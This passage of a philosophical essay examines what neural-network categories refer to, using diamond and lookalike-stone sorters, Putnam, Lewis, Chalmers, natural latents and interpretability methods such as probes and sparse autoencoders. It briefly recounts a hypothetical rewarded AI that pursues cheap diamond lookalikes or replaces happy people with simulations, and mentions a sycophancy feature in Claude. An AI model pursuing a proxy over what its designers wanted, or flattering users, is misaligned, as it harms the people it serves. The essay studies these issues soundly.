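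People's answers are less uniform than this suggests. *Metamorphosis* (Hampton, Estes and Simmons, 2007) used stories about animals such as a hummingbird-like creature that mutated until it looked and acted like a bee, but still had hummingbird-like offspring. A strict believer in essences would say it was still a hummingbird, because the offspring show that its essence hasn't changed. Such answers were rare and depended heavily on how the experimenters set the task. When the stories left out the offspring, most participants judged by appearance and behaviour alone.

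Hampton and colleagues conclude that people more often consider a system of linked causes, and that a big enough change in the system can change an animal's kind. They also discuss a weaker hypothesis from the philosopher Michael Strevens, that people assume only that *something* about being a hummingbird causes the visible features. The latent-variable sorter assumes no more than this, so it doesn't need essences. Jylkkä's theory is more vulnerable, because if people's concepts have different cores, their words may have different referents. The sorter's assumption also doesn't suit every category. In *Causal essentialism in kinds*, Ahn, Taylor and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept a shared underlying cause for categories based on arbitrary criteria than for what they saw as real kinds.

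It is unclear whether language models have such a placeholder. In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues gave transformation stories to two older models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM. In one story, scientists tried to turn a chicken into a worm. The result looked like a chicken but did not produce eggs and "only helped decompose organic matter". The models had to say whether it was a chicken or a worm.

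In GPT-3, a change of purpose made the answer "new thing" about 80 percentage points more likely, while a change of appearance made it 11 points more likely. When the stories gave the thing's composition instead of its purpose, a change of composition had an effect of 46 points and a change of appearance 26. In a third experiment that varied all three, purpose outweighed composition by 74 points for artefacts and 59 for living things, but by only 7 for non-living natural things such as lightning and soil. In that last group, the closest to diamonds, composition outweighed appearance by 43 points. BLOOM showed weaker and more mixed effects.

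These results show that GPT-3 gave more weight to composition than to looks when a story described both. But the stories stated the composition outright, so they did not test for a placeholder, which is a belief that something matters even when nobody has said what it is. Zhang and colleagues gave a smaller GPT-3 model stories from earlier experiments with people. Its answers matched the majority human answer 91 per cent of the time on stories from Hampton and colleagues, in which one animal came to look and act like another, but only 49 per cent of the time on Keil's transformation stories.

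Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 two of Keil's questions in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*. The model answered that the altered raccoon was still a raccoon, because its genes hadn't changed, but that a coffeepot rebuilt as a bird feeder was now a bird feeder. The older GPT-3.5 called the animal both a skunk and a raccoon. Each answer was a single illustration, and Han and colleagues warn that such questions had probably appeared in the training data in some form. Neither study is sound evidence that a model has a category like the second sorter's. A better test would use invented kinds and leave their composition unstated.

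### Ignorance and error

Kripke argued that what people have in their heads is often too little, or too inaccurate, to determine what they refer to. Many people know of Richard Feynman only as a famous physicist. That description fits many others, yet these people still refer to Feynman. Sometimes the description fits the wrong thing, as when Luke's one belief about Peano is true of Gödel. Jylkkä gives Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis's example of an error about a substance. Suppose someone thinks of gold as the yellow, shiny, malleable metal. Gold heated until it became a gas would be none of these things, but it would still be gold.

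The gas is a counterexample to a list of surface signs, but it is consistent with the description "whatever underlies the yellow colour, shine and malleability of the stuff around here", because it contains the same element. The second sorter treats diamond dust similarly. The detector has only the list, so the dust falls outside its category.

The argument from ignorance is harder to answer. An internalist can say that Luke's rule is "the person called Peano by those I got the name from". Luke may never have stated this rule to himself, but he would presumably accept it if he learned the whole history of the name. The rule picks out the right referent because it includes the causal theory's chain. This answer works for Luke because he can consider where he got a word.

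A stone sorter may not be able to do this. Suppose someone emails the latent-variable sorter from diamond country to twinstone country before any chemist has tested a stone. If its rule is "whatever underlies these signs around here", its category refers to twinstone on arrival. If the rule is "whatever underlies them in the stones I learned from", the category still refers to diamond. Oscar could make this distinction after a trip to Twin Earth, because he would remember drinking something else at home. But the sorter keeps no record of where its training stones came from. If local chemists then tested some twinstones, it would learn that its kind contained no carbon. The internalist must either accept that the move changed the referent or appeal to a history that the sorter doesn't represent.

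"Whatever underlies these signs" can also be too vague to select one thing. Ruby and sapphire are the same mineral, coloured by different impurities. As *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024) notes, traces of chromium make ruby red, and iron and titanium make sapphire blue. A ruby's hardness, however, comes from the mineral's structure. Internal relations do help here. A variable that the sorter uses mainly to predict hardness is a better candidate for referring to the mineral, and one used mainly to predict colour is a better candidate for referring to the impurity. If the sorter uses one variable for both, its internal states may not settle whether that variable refers to the mineral or the impurity.

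### Whether the description brings the world back in

Critics may object that the internalist's description already relies on the environment. "The clear liquid around here" picks out H₂O only because H₂O is around here. *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* makes a related criticism of hybrid accounts of Twin Earth, which combine internal and external factors, saying that they "don't ease the pain so much as describe it".

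The objection applies to "this look" as well as "around here", since both describe something outside the network. Suppose an engineer miswires a camera so that blue stones produce the pixel values that clear stones used to produce. The detector receives the same numbers and has the same internal states as before, but the stones in front of the camera look different. Internally, the detector responds to certain numbers, and describing it as responding to clear stones assumes a normal camera. If the referents of "clear" and "liquid" depend on the world outside the network, a description that uses such words can't be purely narrow.

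An internalist can reply that the descriptions are only approximations for human readers. On this view, the narrow content is the rule, which was never meant to contain its referent. The word "I" has the same rule for every speaker, and the rule is legitimate even though "I" has a referent only when a particular speaker uses it. This is a good reply to the charge of smuggling, but an internalist who gives it concedes that internal states alone don't determine reference.

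The rule still explains a difference that training history alone does not. Suppose engineers train the detector and the latent-variable sorter on the same diamonds with the same labels. A causal theory based only on what the samples have in common must give both categories the same referent. Yet new evidence about a stone's composition can lead the latent-variable sorter to withdraw the label "diamond", while the detector will keep it whatever chemists find. An internalist can explain this by saying that the detector's category has the role of marking an appearance, while the other sorter's marks a kind that explains the appearance.

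What fills the second role depends on the world. Before the chemists' results arrive, someone who had inspected every number in the latent-variable sorter would still have to examine the stones to find out whether the sorter's kind is diamond or twinstone.

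## Whether nature singles out one referent or nothing does

Examining the stones would show which mineral they are, but not whether a network's category refers to that mineral or to its appearance, because a diamond is also a clear stone of a certain weight. Some philosophers think that no deeper fact settles this, for machines or for people. Others think that nature itself divides things into kinds, and that these divisions help settle what a category refers to.

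### A coin detector moves to Panama

In the 1980s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. When someone inserts a US quarter, the detector goes into a state Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some metal slugs put it into the same state. Dennett holds that accepting a slug is a mistake only because the people who design, own and use the device want it to detect quarters. Without those people, nothing would make it a quarter detector instead of a quarter-or-slug detector.

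Someone then ships the detector to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa from the same stock as the US quarter, and standard vending machines can't tell balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from quarters. Once the detector is used to detect balboas, it is right when it accepts a balboa and wrong when it accepts a US quarter, although nothing inside it has changed. According to Dennett, if the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the detector because it could pick out balboas, Q means "balboa" from the first coin. If the device reached Panama by accident, Q means nothing at first, and comes to mean "balboa" once someone notices that the device is useful and puts it to work.

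Dennett's account implies that the diamond-trained network would be right about its first twinstone if its new owners had bought it to find twinstones. The deployment view implies the same, but Dennett also applies his account to people. Suppose Jones looks at an animal on a planet of "schmorses", which only trained biologists with special equipment can tell from horses. Many philosophers insist that there is a fact about whether he wrongly believes he is seeing a horse or rightly believes he is seeing a schmorse. Dennett denies that there is any fact beyond the considerations that apply to the coin detector. If he is right, a network that gets its purposes from its owners is in no worse a position than Jones.

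The franchise holder wants legal tender, which is enough to make accepting a slug a mistake. But if a stone sorter's owners have never considered whether they want the mineral or its appearance, Dennett would say there is nothing more to find out.

### Shuffling the referents

In the late 1970s, Putnam raised a more radical possibility, arguing that if people's words refer to whatever makes their theories true, every word will always have a huge number of equally good referents. *The Limits of Realism* (Button 2013) illustrates the argument with three objects, two of which are cats. It works equally well with three stones, Alpha, Beta and Gamma. Alpha and Beta are diamonds and Gamma is a twinstone, so "Alpha is a diamond", "Beta is a diamond" and "Gamma is not a diamond" are all true. We can keep these words the same and shuffle what they refer to.

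| Expression | Ordinary referent | Shuffled referent |
|---|---|---|
| "Alpha" | stone 1 | stone 2 |
| "Beta" | stone 2 | stone 3 |
| "Gamma" | stone 3 | stone 1 |
| "diamond" | stones 1 and 2 | stones 2 and 3 |

All three sentences are still true. "Alpha" now refers to stone 2, which "diamond" now applies to, and the other two sentences are true for similar reasons. But "diamond" now applies to one diamond and one twinstone, and not to the other diamond.

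The trick works for any number of objects. Let π be the shuffle, which sends each object to exactly one object and never sends two objects to the same place. A name that referred to *x* now refers to π(*x*), and a word that applied to the set *S* now applies to π(*S*), the set of objects that π assigns to the members of *S*. Then

*x* is in *S* if and only if π(*x*) is in π(*S*)

so no sentence changes from true to false or from false to true. Adding more truths, such as "Alpha contains carbon", doesn't help, because the shuffle applies to "contains carbon" too.

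Button emphasises that Putnam used the argument to reduce an opposing view to absurdity. That view holds that truth is a correspondence between words and a mind-independent world, and that even an ideal theory might be radically false. Putnam did not conclude that words have no definite referents. Haukioja (2017) counts Putnam's argument among three central arguments about indeterminate reference in analytic philosophy, along with Willard Van Orman Quine's about translation and Kripke's about following rules.

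Causation seems to offer an easy reply to the argument. People learned the name "Alpha" from stone 1, and stone 2 played no part in this. Button accepts that the argument loses much of its force if an interpretation has to respect such connections. Putnam replied that the appeal to causation is "just more theory". Saying that reference requires a causal connection adds another sentence to the theory, and the words "causal connection" can be reinterpreted under the shuffle so that this sentence also comes out true.

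Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, answers that Putnam has confused satisfying a causal limit on reference with making the sentence "causation limits reference" true. If causation limits what words refer to, an interpretation has to respect the actual causal connections, and making that sentence true isn't enough. This reply seems right, and it protects any theory on which training or function fixes reference, because these theories also appeal to facts about the world and not to what anyone says about those facts.

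The reply is less helpful in the twinstone case. Causation rules out the shuffled interpretation, but the diamond network was trained on stones that were both diamonds and clear stones of a certain weight. Its causal history therefore fits both "diamond" and "anything with this look and weight", which is the qua problem again.

### Better and worse candidates

Lewis thought that something else had to limit reference, and he looked for it in the referents themselves. Most of the things a word could refer to are arbitrary combinations, such as Lewis's example of an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A few classes have boundaries that follow real sameness and difference in nature, and Lewis proposed that these natural classes are better candidates for reference. Philosophers now call this idea reference magnetism, as if natural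 kinds attracted words.

Naturalness comes in degrees. For Lewis, the most natural properties are the fundamental ones that physics discovers, such as mass and charge. The longer the chain of definitions connecting another property to these, the less natural that property is. The class of silver things is more natural than the class of metal things, which is more natural than the class of green things. The correct interpretation best balances the naturalness of the referents against the truth of what people say. Lewis accepted that how much weight each should get is vague, so a moderate amount of indeterminacy remains.

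In the earlier test with 50 twinstones among 1,000 stones, the look-and-weight reading makes all of the diamond-trained network's answers true, and the mineral reading makes 950 true. The diamond lattice has a fairly short definition in physical terms, while a definition of the look would have to cover how a stone bends and reflects light and how a camera records the result. So diamond is probably more natural, but Lewis's account has no rule for weighing this against the 50 errors.

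Naturalness is more useful for ruling out makeshift candidates such as "diamond or twinstone", which has a longer definition than either mineral alone. It can't favour diamond over twinstone, because they are presumably equally natural. To conclude that one network's category refers to diamond and the other's to twinstone, Lewis would have to consider which stones were in front of each camera, which reintroduces causation.

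Van Fraassen rejects the search for such a constraint. He holds that Putnam's paradox disappears once an account of language includes the people who use it and their purposes, without any claims about nature's own divisions.

### Who decides that fool's gold isn't gold

Chalmers makes a different objection in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*. He accepts that naturalness often matters to reference but denies that it affects reference independently of what speakers think. For example, "gold" refers to the element and not to the mixed class of gold and fool's gold. Radical externalists explain this partly by the element's being more natural, whatever speakers would say about it. Chalmers explains it by how speakers judge: once they learn all the relevant facts, they conclude that fool's gold isn't gold. In effect, they already use "gold" for the *natural* kind that has a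 certain role.

He points out that naturalness matters a good deal to what "mass" refers to, less for "weight" and hardly at all for "Canberra". This matches how much naturalness speakers attribute to each thing. If naturalness affected reference independently of what speakers think, there would be no obvious reason for the match.

Chalmers also considers what would follow if naturalness could override speakers' judgements even when they knew all the facts and had thought carefully. "Europe" might then refer to a rectangle, because a rectangle is simpler than the complicated area that people take Europe to be, and almost everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. Chalmers finds this view bizarre and sees no evidence for it. But if naturalness never overrides such judgements, it seems to add little to what they already determine about reference.

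He leaves naturalness a limited role in cases where speakers reason badly or where their dispositions don't settle what a word refers to. For example, nobody has added every pair of numbers, and people make mistakes with large ones. Their plus sign could still refer to addition, rather than to some strange operation that matches their errors, partly because addition is so natural.

This argument relies on speakers who can learn some chemistry and reconsider. The latent-variable sorter can do something similar, but the detector can't. It labels twinstones "diamond" whatever a chemist reports. That disposition counts against a claim a reference magnetist might make, that the detector has no disposition about carbon either way and so naturalness can select the mineral. If the system's judgements have the authority that Chalmers gives to speakers' judgements, the detector's category refers to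 the look. The magnetist can reply that the detector never makes an informed judgement, so there is no such judgement for naturalness to overrule. Chalmers's argument about people doesn't refute that reply, but it removes the main evidence for magnetism, which came from what informed speakers say about cases like gold.

### A variable that different learners can share

Lewis measured naturalness by distance from fundamental physics, whereas John Wentworth and David Lorell look for it in the statistics of what a learner observes. Their paper *Natural Latents* (2025) begins with a problem that Quine made famous, that two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures. They ask when one learner can be sure of expressing its latent variable in terms of another learner's.

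Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each uses a latent variable to explain why the observations go together. Alice's latent variable, Λ, is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. Wentworth and Lorell call one of them mediation, which requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent for anyone who already knows Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

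The other is redundancy, which requires each observation, taken alone, to determine Λ almost completely. In terms of entropy, there is a small number ε such that

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

The temperature of a gas in a closed container approximately meets both conditions when X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions. Either region gives a very good estimate of the temperature and, given the temperature, the details of one region barely help predict the other's. The colour of a bicycle meets the redundancy condition for small patches in a photograph of it, since any of the patches reveals the colour. But the patches may also share other features, such as the lighting, so the colour alone might not meet the mediation condition.

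Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and each use a latent variable that satisfies mediation. They may disagree about everything else. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

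The proof is simple when the conditions hold exactly. Alice can calculate her variable from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two calculations always agree. Once Bob knows the value of his variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent for him, so the two calculations are too. Let *p* be the probability, given what Bob knows, that the calculation from X₁ gives some particular value. Because the calculations always agree, the probability that both give that value is also *p*. The calculation from X₂ has the same probability of giving it, so by independence the probability that both do is *p* × *p*. Therefore *p* = *p*², so *p* is 0 or 1, and Bob can determine the value of Alice's variable from his own.

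No weaker condition would guarantee that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's. Suppose Bob chooses X₁ itself as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. Alice's variable is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ determines it. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's variable too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

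When the conditions hold only approximately, someone who knows Bob's variable has a remaining uncertainty about Alice's of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records the median result and then does the same again. The two medians usually match, and the redundancy error is about 0.058 bits, so the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

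The guarantee weakens fairly quickly as observations become less reliable. Suppose half of all stones are diamonds, and that a stone's photograph and weight each indicate the right kind 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The kind satisfies mediation exactly, and each observation leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem then limits Bob's uncertainty about the kind to about 0.16 bits, compared with one bit if he knew nothing. If each observation were right only 90 per cent of the time, the limit would be 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing.

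Natural latents don't exist for every pair of observations. Where they do, Wentworth and Lorell expect many different learners to use them, because a natural latent contains the least information needed to account for the connection between the observations. The theorem doesn't prove this informal prediction.

### The DNA sequence of a tree

On the online forum LessWrong, Wentworth has used the DNA of a tree species as an example of a natural latent. The trees of a species have slightly different DNA, but they share a consensus sequence, roughly the version typical of the species. Given this sequence and some general knowledge, the trees are approximately independent of one another. Any moderate number of trees is also enough to estimate the sequence. The sequence is therefore an approximate natural latent over separate groups of trees.

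Long before people could read this sequence, they inferred that something like it existed, because something had to carry the information that made the trees so similar. Wentworth uses the example to distinguish knowing that a variable exists from knowing its value. A botanist who had never heard of DNA could have had a variable for whatever the trees inherited in common without knowing its value.

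Someone who believes in reference to hidden structure needs a case like this, because the variable concerns something inside the trees and the botanist can reason with it before discovering its value. But the botanist, like the latent-variable sorter, has a state for the unknown thing, so the example doesn't show that a category without such a state, like the detector's, refers to anything hidden.

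### Lookalike diamonds

The DNA example also came up in a dispute on LessWrong about whether Wentworth's abstractions capture anything beyond outward appearance. In an earlier version of his theory, an abstraction was the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. A critic pointed out that someone who sees a nail across a room gets information about its shape and colour but not about the iron atoms inside it, since another mixture of metals might have the same colour and weight.

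The critic then imagined an AI system that receives a reward for acquiring diamonds and comes to value them. If its abstraction of diamond consists of hardness, shine and density, the carbon lattice isn't part of what it values. A capable system would look for a cheaper material with the same properties and produce that instead. The critic thought a system that valued happy people might similarly replace them with simple simulations that only behaved like them, if it could make such simulations.

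Wentworth replied that "far away" can mean distant in time as well as in space. The inside of one tree carries information about the inside of another because both inherited their DNA from common ancestors, and this connection need not be visible on the surface of either tree. He added that people can have concepts of things they haven't observed or can't observe.

A similar argument may apply inside a single diamond, although diamonds don't inherit their structure from one another. The lattice repeats, so a physicist who knows how the atoms bond in one part of the crystal can predict how they bond in another. Given the lattice, the small vibrations of atoms in distant parts should be roughly independent. The lattice would then be a natural latent over parts of the crystal, even though it is invisible to the naked eye.

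So Wentworth is right that his theory doesn't exclude inner structure, but his reply mostly doesn't answer the critic's worry about the rewarded system. That system will value the lattice only if it has formed an abstraction that includes the lattice. The existence of a natural latent over microscopic parts of a crystal doesn't show that a system trained on ordinary views of diamonds has formed such an abstraction.

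Another participant questioned whether the worry made sense, arguing that a material that behaves exactly like diamond in every interaction is diamond for all practical purposes, whatever it contains. This may be reasonable for a perfect duplicate, but twinstone need not behave like diamond in every interaction.

### The theorem in two countries

The two stone networks provide a test of whether natural latents determine reference. Both conditions for a natural latent concern only the latent variable and the probabilities of the observations. The photographs and weights have exactly the same probabilities in diamond country and twinstone country, so a variable that is natural over these observations in one country is also natural over them in the other, whether carbon or something else produces them.

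When the conditions hold exactly, the variable can't distinguish the minerals even within one country. Redundancy requires the photograph alone to determine the variable's value, so a twinstone with the same photograph as a diamond must get the same value.

Approximate natural latents have looser conditions, so a diamond's look and its hidden structure can both qualify. Suppose half the stones in a large pile have the diamond look, which the photograph and the weight each reveal perfectly, and 1 in 1,000 of those stones is a twinstone. The variable "has the look" meets both conditions exactly. "Has a carbon lattice" misses each condition by about 0.006 bits, so it also counts as an approximate natural latent unless we set the error limit below that. The theorem implies that someone who knows whether a stone has the look has at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the lattice.

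The look and the lattice are almost interchangeable for predicting photographs and weights, but they differ for every twinstone. Whether the category refers to the look or the lattice matters only for twinstones, which are so rare that they fall within the theorem's margin of error. Choosing the variable with the smaller error as the referent would favor the look, as using mutual information did.

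The DNA example leads to the same result. Several different three-letter sections of DNA can code for the same component of a protein, so in principle two species on different planets could have different sequences but build the same proteins. Suppose both species are trees that early botanists could not have told apart. Botanists on both planets would then have observed the same patterns and could have inferred the same variable, "whatever sequence these trees share", but its value would be a different sequence on each planet.

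In both examples, the theory identifies a role that something in the world fills. This is close to Chalmers's rule from situations to referents, but Wentworth and Lorell have the advantage of giving exact conditions under which different learners can match their roles. Their theorem explains translation, as they intended. But if Alice lives in diamond country and Bob in twinstone country, she could translate her variable perfectly into his even if an externalist is right that the two variables refer to different minerals.

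### Which observations count

A defender of natural latents could try to bring in the lattice by adding observations. Suppose X₁ is a heat conduction test, X₂ is a chemical test, and each reveals whether a stone has a carbon lattice. The lattice is then a natural latent over the two tests in any pile containing both minerals. The two countries are also no longer twins, because diamonds pass the tests and twinstones fail them.

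But the look is still a natural latent over the photograph and the weight. The theorem applies to whichever pair of observations we choose and gives no reason to prefer one pair to another. If we combine all four observations into one set, redundancy requires the photograph alone to determine the variable, and no photograph can show whether a stone is a diamond or a twinstone. So if twinstones are common, no variable that separates the two minerals can meet the condition.

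If we say that the stone networks' categories refer to the lattice because it is natural over heat and chemical tests, we rely on observations the networks never make. An externalist may accept this, but needs a reason to choose those tests, such as that the engineers used them to label the training stones. That reason comes from the training history, not from the theorem.

Adding more tests doesn't solve the problem either. For any limited list of tests, we can imagine a stone that gives the same results as diamond on every one but has a different structure. If the list included every possible observation, it would be much less clear that a stone with the same results wasn't diamond.

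A related criticism is that naturalness depends on the observer. In another discussion on LessWrong, a questioner suggested that pressure is useful only because people care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared about the position of one particular particle would have no use for it. Wentworth replied that this person would still do best to use pressure, temperature and volume, because a gas is chaotic and nobody could predict where the particle would be much later without extraordinarily precise measurements. Which variables are useful therefore depends much more on the limits of observation than on the person's goals. The questioner concluded that observers with different senses might have different natural abstractions, and Wentworth agreed.

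This doesn't make naturalness arbitrary, because the world limits which variables are good for prediction, even if an observer's senses limit them further. Another participant contrasted pressure with the point on a map that divides the population of the United States in half, which anyone can define but which explains very little. But Wentworth's naturalness does depend partly on the observer, unlike Lewis's, which was supposed to belong to the referents whatever anyone could observe. For an observer who will only ever receive photographs and weights, the most natural variable may well be how a thing looks.

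Wentworth expects the differences between observers to matter less as they become more capable. A general intelligence can learn new abstractions as needed and extend its senses with instruments, as people do with thermal cameras. A capable system that began with only photographs and weights might build a chemical sensor and discover the lattice. It would then have a separate state for the lattice, which neither stone network has.

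## What interpretability methods can show about a category's referent

Researchers have to examine a model's activations to find out whether it has a separate state for the lattice. Each of the several methods for doing this can lead to a claim such as "this direction represents diamond". There is often good evidence that the model has such a state and uses it, but the evidence about what the state refers to is weaker, because the researcher supplies part of the answer.

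*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the confusion to the word "feature". Researchers use it for something inside a model, such as a direction in its activations, and also for a property of the input, such as being a curve. In philosophers' terms, the internal item is the vehicle of a representation, and what it represents is the content. Two people can agree that a direction in the stone network is a vehicle and still disagree about whether its content is diamond or the look of diamond.

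The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for whether a state represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the state, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent. Chalmers regards the possibility of misrepresentation as a check on theories of content, not as something that helps to determine content. The stones example seems to support him. The diamond feature misrepresents whenever it is active for a dull pebble, whether it is about the look or the mineral. If it is about the mineral, it also misrepresents when it is active for a twinstone. Misrepresentation is possible on both readings, so we can't use this criterion to choose between them.

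### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether one layer of a stone network carries information about diamond. They run 1,000 stones through the network, record the list of activations *a* for each, and label each stone 1 if it is a diamond and 0 if it isn't. Then they look for a direction *w* and a constant *b* that make

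*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*))

close to 1 for the diamonds and close to 0 for the rest, where *w*·*a* is the strength of the direction *w* on that stone. The network itself stays frozen. If the probe also does well on new stones, the layer carries information about the property in a form that a simple classifier can read.

Researchers name a probe after its labels. If the diamonds in a pile are exactly the stones with the look, someone who labels by chemistry and someone who labels by eye will write down the same 1s and 0s, and the same fitting procedure will give both of them the same *w* and *b*. The "lattice probe" and the "look probe" are then the same probe, and they could differ only if the pile included stones with one property but not the other.

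Chalmers points out that researchers have to know the right answers before they can train a probe. The answers are easy to know in artificial settings. Belinda Li and colleagues, for example, used a network trained on sentences about a miniature world, such as "The key is in the chest", and probed for whether the chest contained the key. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name the model had tied to which country. The three probes could together produce statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". This method is more flexible than training a probe for every statement, but the researchers still decided in advance that the statements would be about people and countries.

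A probe can also succeed when the model doesn't use the information the probe decodes. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a probe that uses a language model's activations at one layer to predict whether the model will refuse a request. Such a probe shows that refusal can be decoded at that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier state could influence both the layer's activations and the refusal.

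Williams and colleagues describe a dispute in which this gap mattered. Researchers had found they could read from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and one group described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes generalised badly, and that a state isn't a belief unless it drives behaviour appropriate to its content. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and altered the states to see whether the model's outputs changed accordingly.

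### Interventions

Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by altering it. In causal tracing, the version of this test that Chalmers discusses, they damage part of a computation and find which repair restores the answer. Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and recorded its activations as it answered "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer gave that answer, then put original activations back at different points in the network. Apart from the last layer before the output, certain activations in a middle layer did the most to restore "Paris". Researchers can also retrain that layer so that the model places the tower in Rome. The altered model then generates advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

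The travel advice is better evidence about content than the word "Rome" alone, because the change carried over to a different question in a way that fits a belief about location. But Chalmers also reports that the altered model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and that "cheese" and "fromage" are treated quite separately, which suggests that the method found states tied more to words than to concepts. He classes causal tracing as almost entirely a test of how a state is used, since it doesn't examine what in the world causes the state.

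In the stone network, amplifying the diamond feature would make the output "diamond" more likely and open the chute to the safe. This would show that the network uses the feature to sort stones. A feature for how diamonds look would have the same effect in a network that sorts by look. Researchers who take the output word to mean the mineral will be inclined to say that the feature is about the mineral, but they already assumed this when they interpreted the output.

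Deleting information has a similar problem. In Iterative Null Space Projection, researchers train a linear probe for a property, remove the direction it uses, and repeat until no linear probe can find the property. Williams and colleagues report Harding's objection that this method fails to distinguish the content researchers have in mind from a confounding one. A model that fails at its task after the deletion may therefore have relied on the confounding content instead. In a pile where look and mineral coincide, removing every direction that predicts the mineral also removes every direction that predicts the look, so the sorter would fail whether its feature was about the mineral or the look.

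### Sparse autoencoders

With probes, researchers have to choose a property before they start. A sparse autoencoder produces candidates without one. It is a second network, which researchers train to copy the activations of the first after passing them through a wide middle layer where almost every unit is zero. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write the two steps as

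*z* = σ(*xW*enc + *b*enc)

*x̂* = *zW*dec + *b*dec

Here *x* is the list of activations, *z* is the middle layer, *x̂* is the copy, and σ is a function that leaves most of *z* at zero. Training makes *x̂* resemble *x* while keeping *z* sparse. Each unit of *z* is a feature. Its column in *W*enc determines when it is active, and its row in *W*dec determines what it adds to the copy.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet came from an autoencoder of this kind. According to Chalmers, the largest one in that study had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, although Claude did the interpreting. Coverage was also uneven, since only a little over half of London's boroughs seemed to have their own units.

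Autoencoder training uses no facts about what caused the activations, and it doesn't test how the model uses them. It divides the activations into parts that researchers can then study, and other divisions may be possible. Williams and colleagues discuss "feature splitting", in which the experimenters' choices lead to more or fewer features, with finer or coarser contents. For a stone network, one autoencoder might have a single unit for clear gems, while a larger one might have separate units for diamonds and white sapphires. Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be one true division, and think researchers should judge each by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control.

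An obvious pattern in a unit's activity may not reveal a concept. One unit in Claude is active when the model is being sycophantic, and researchers labeled it "sycophancy". Chalmers objects that someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. The label would fit the unit's activity whether the unit represents sycophancy or is part of a disposition to flatter.

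### What features do when researchers remove them

Several studies from 2026 investigate what these units contribute to a model's output. Liu and Deng start from the weights and use no text. They compare a feature's encoder column with the model's table of input words to predict which words will switch the feature on. They compare its decoder row with the output table to predict which words the feature will make more likely. They count a feature as "semantic" if its top ten words are spelled alike and have similar representations in the model, and its effect is concentrated on few words.

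On the output side, an average of 24 per cent of features per layer passed all three tests in Google's Gemma-2-2B, and about 26 per cent in the larger Gemma-2-9B. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the pass rate rose from almost zero in the early layers to over 50 per cent in the last. These percentages depend on Liu and Deng's choice to set the cut-offs at the median scores from a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model.

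To check the predictions, Liu and Deng removed up to 100 semantic features per layer in two of the models. They compared each with a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and wrote a vector of the same length. They measured the change in the score that the model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. Removing the semantic feature changed the score of its top word more than removing the comparison feature did in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for comparison features. Liu and Deng also found features that mainly affected attention, the process that moves information between positions in the text. An accurate description of the passages in which such a feature is active could still omit what the feature does.

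One Gemma feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". The weights connect the feature to these words, but the natural description of it as being about cold depends on a reader who knows what the words mean to connect them to low temperatures. The same would be true of saying that a feature is about diamonds because it promotes "diamond", "diamonds" and "Diamond", and that claim would also raise the dispute about whether a model's words refer.

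Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested features that respond to a single word and its variants. They searched 3.9 million features from six models, then removed the single-word features at 208 layers across seven combinations of model and autoencoder. At 178 of those layers, removal significantly lowered the model's score for the word, after correction for the large number of tests.

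The result also depended on which autoencoder the researchers used. On the same model, the loss of features from two families of autoencoders was hard to compensate for. With a third family, LlamaScope, other parts of the model quickly compensated, and the word returned to within twice its original rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Cho and colleagues suspect that differences in how the autoencoders were trained explain this. A state might therefore seem necessary or dispensable partly because of the autoencoder used to find it, which is a problem for using necessity as a test of what the model represents.

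Even with one autoencoder, a feature's effect can change from prompt to prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in word scores. They used three kinds of autoencoder and tested two groups of features. One group helped the model recall which country a city is in. The other was active in tasks where the answer depended on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random sequence.

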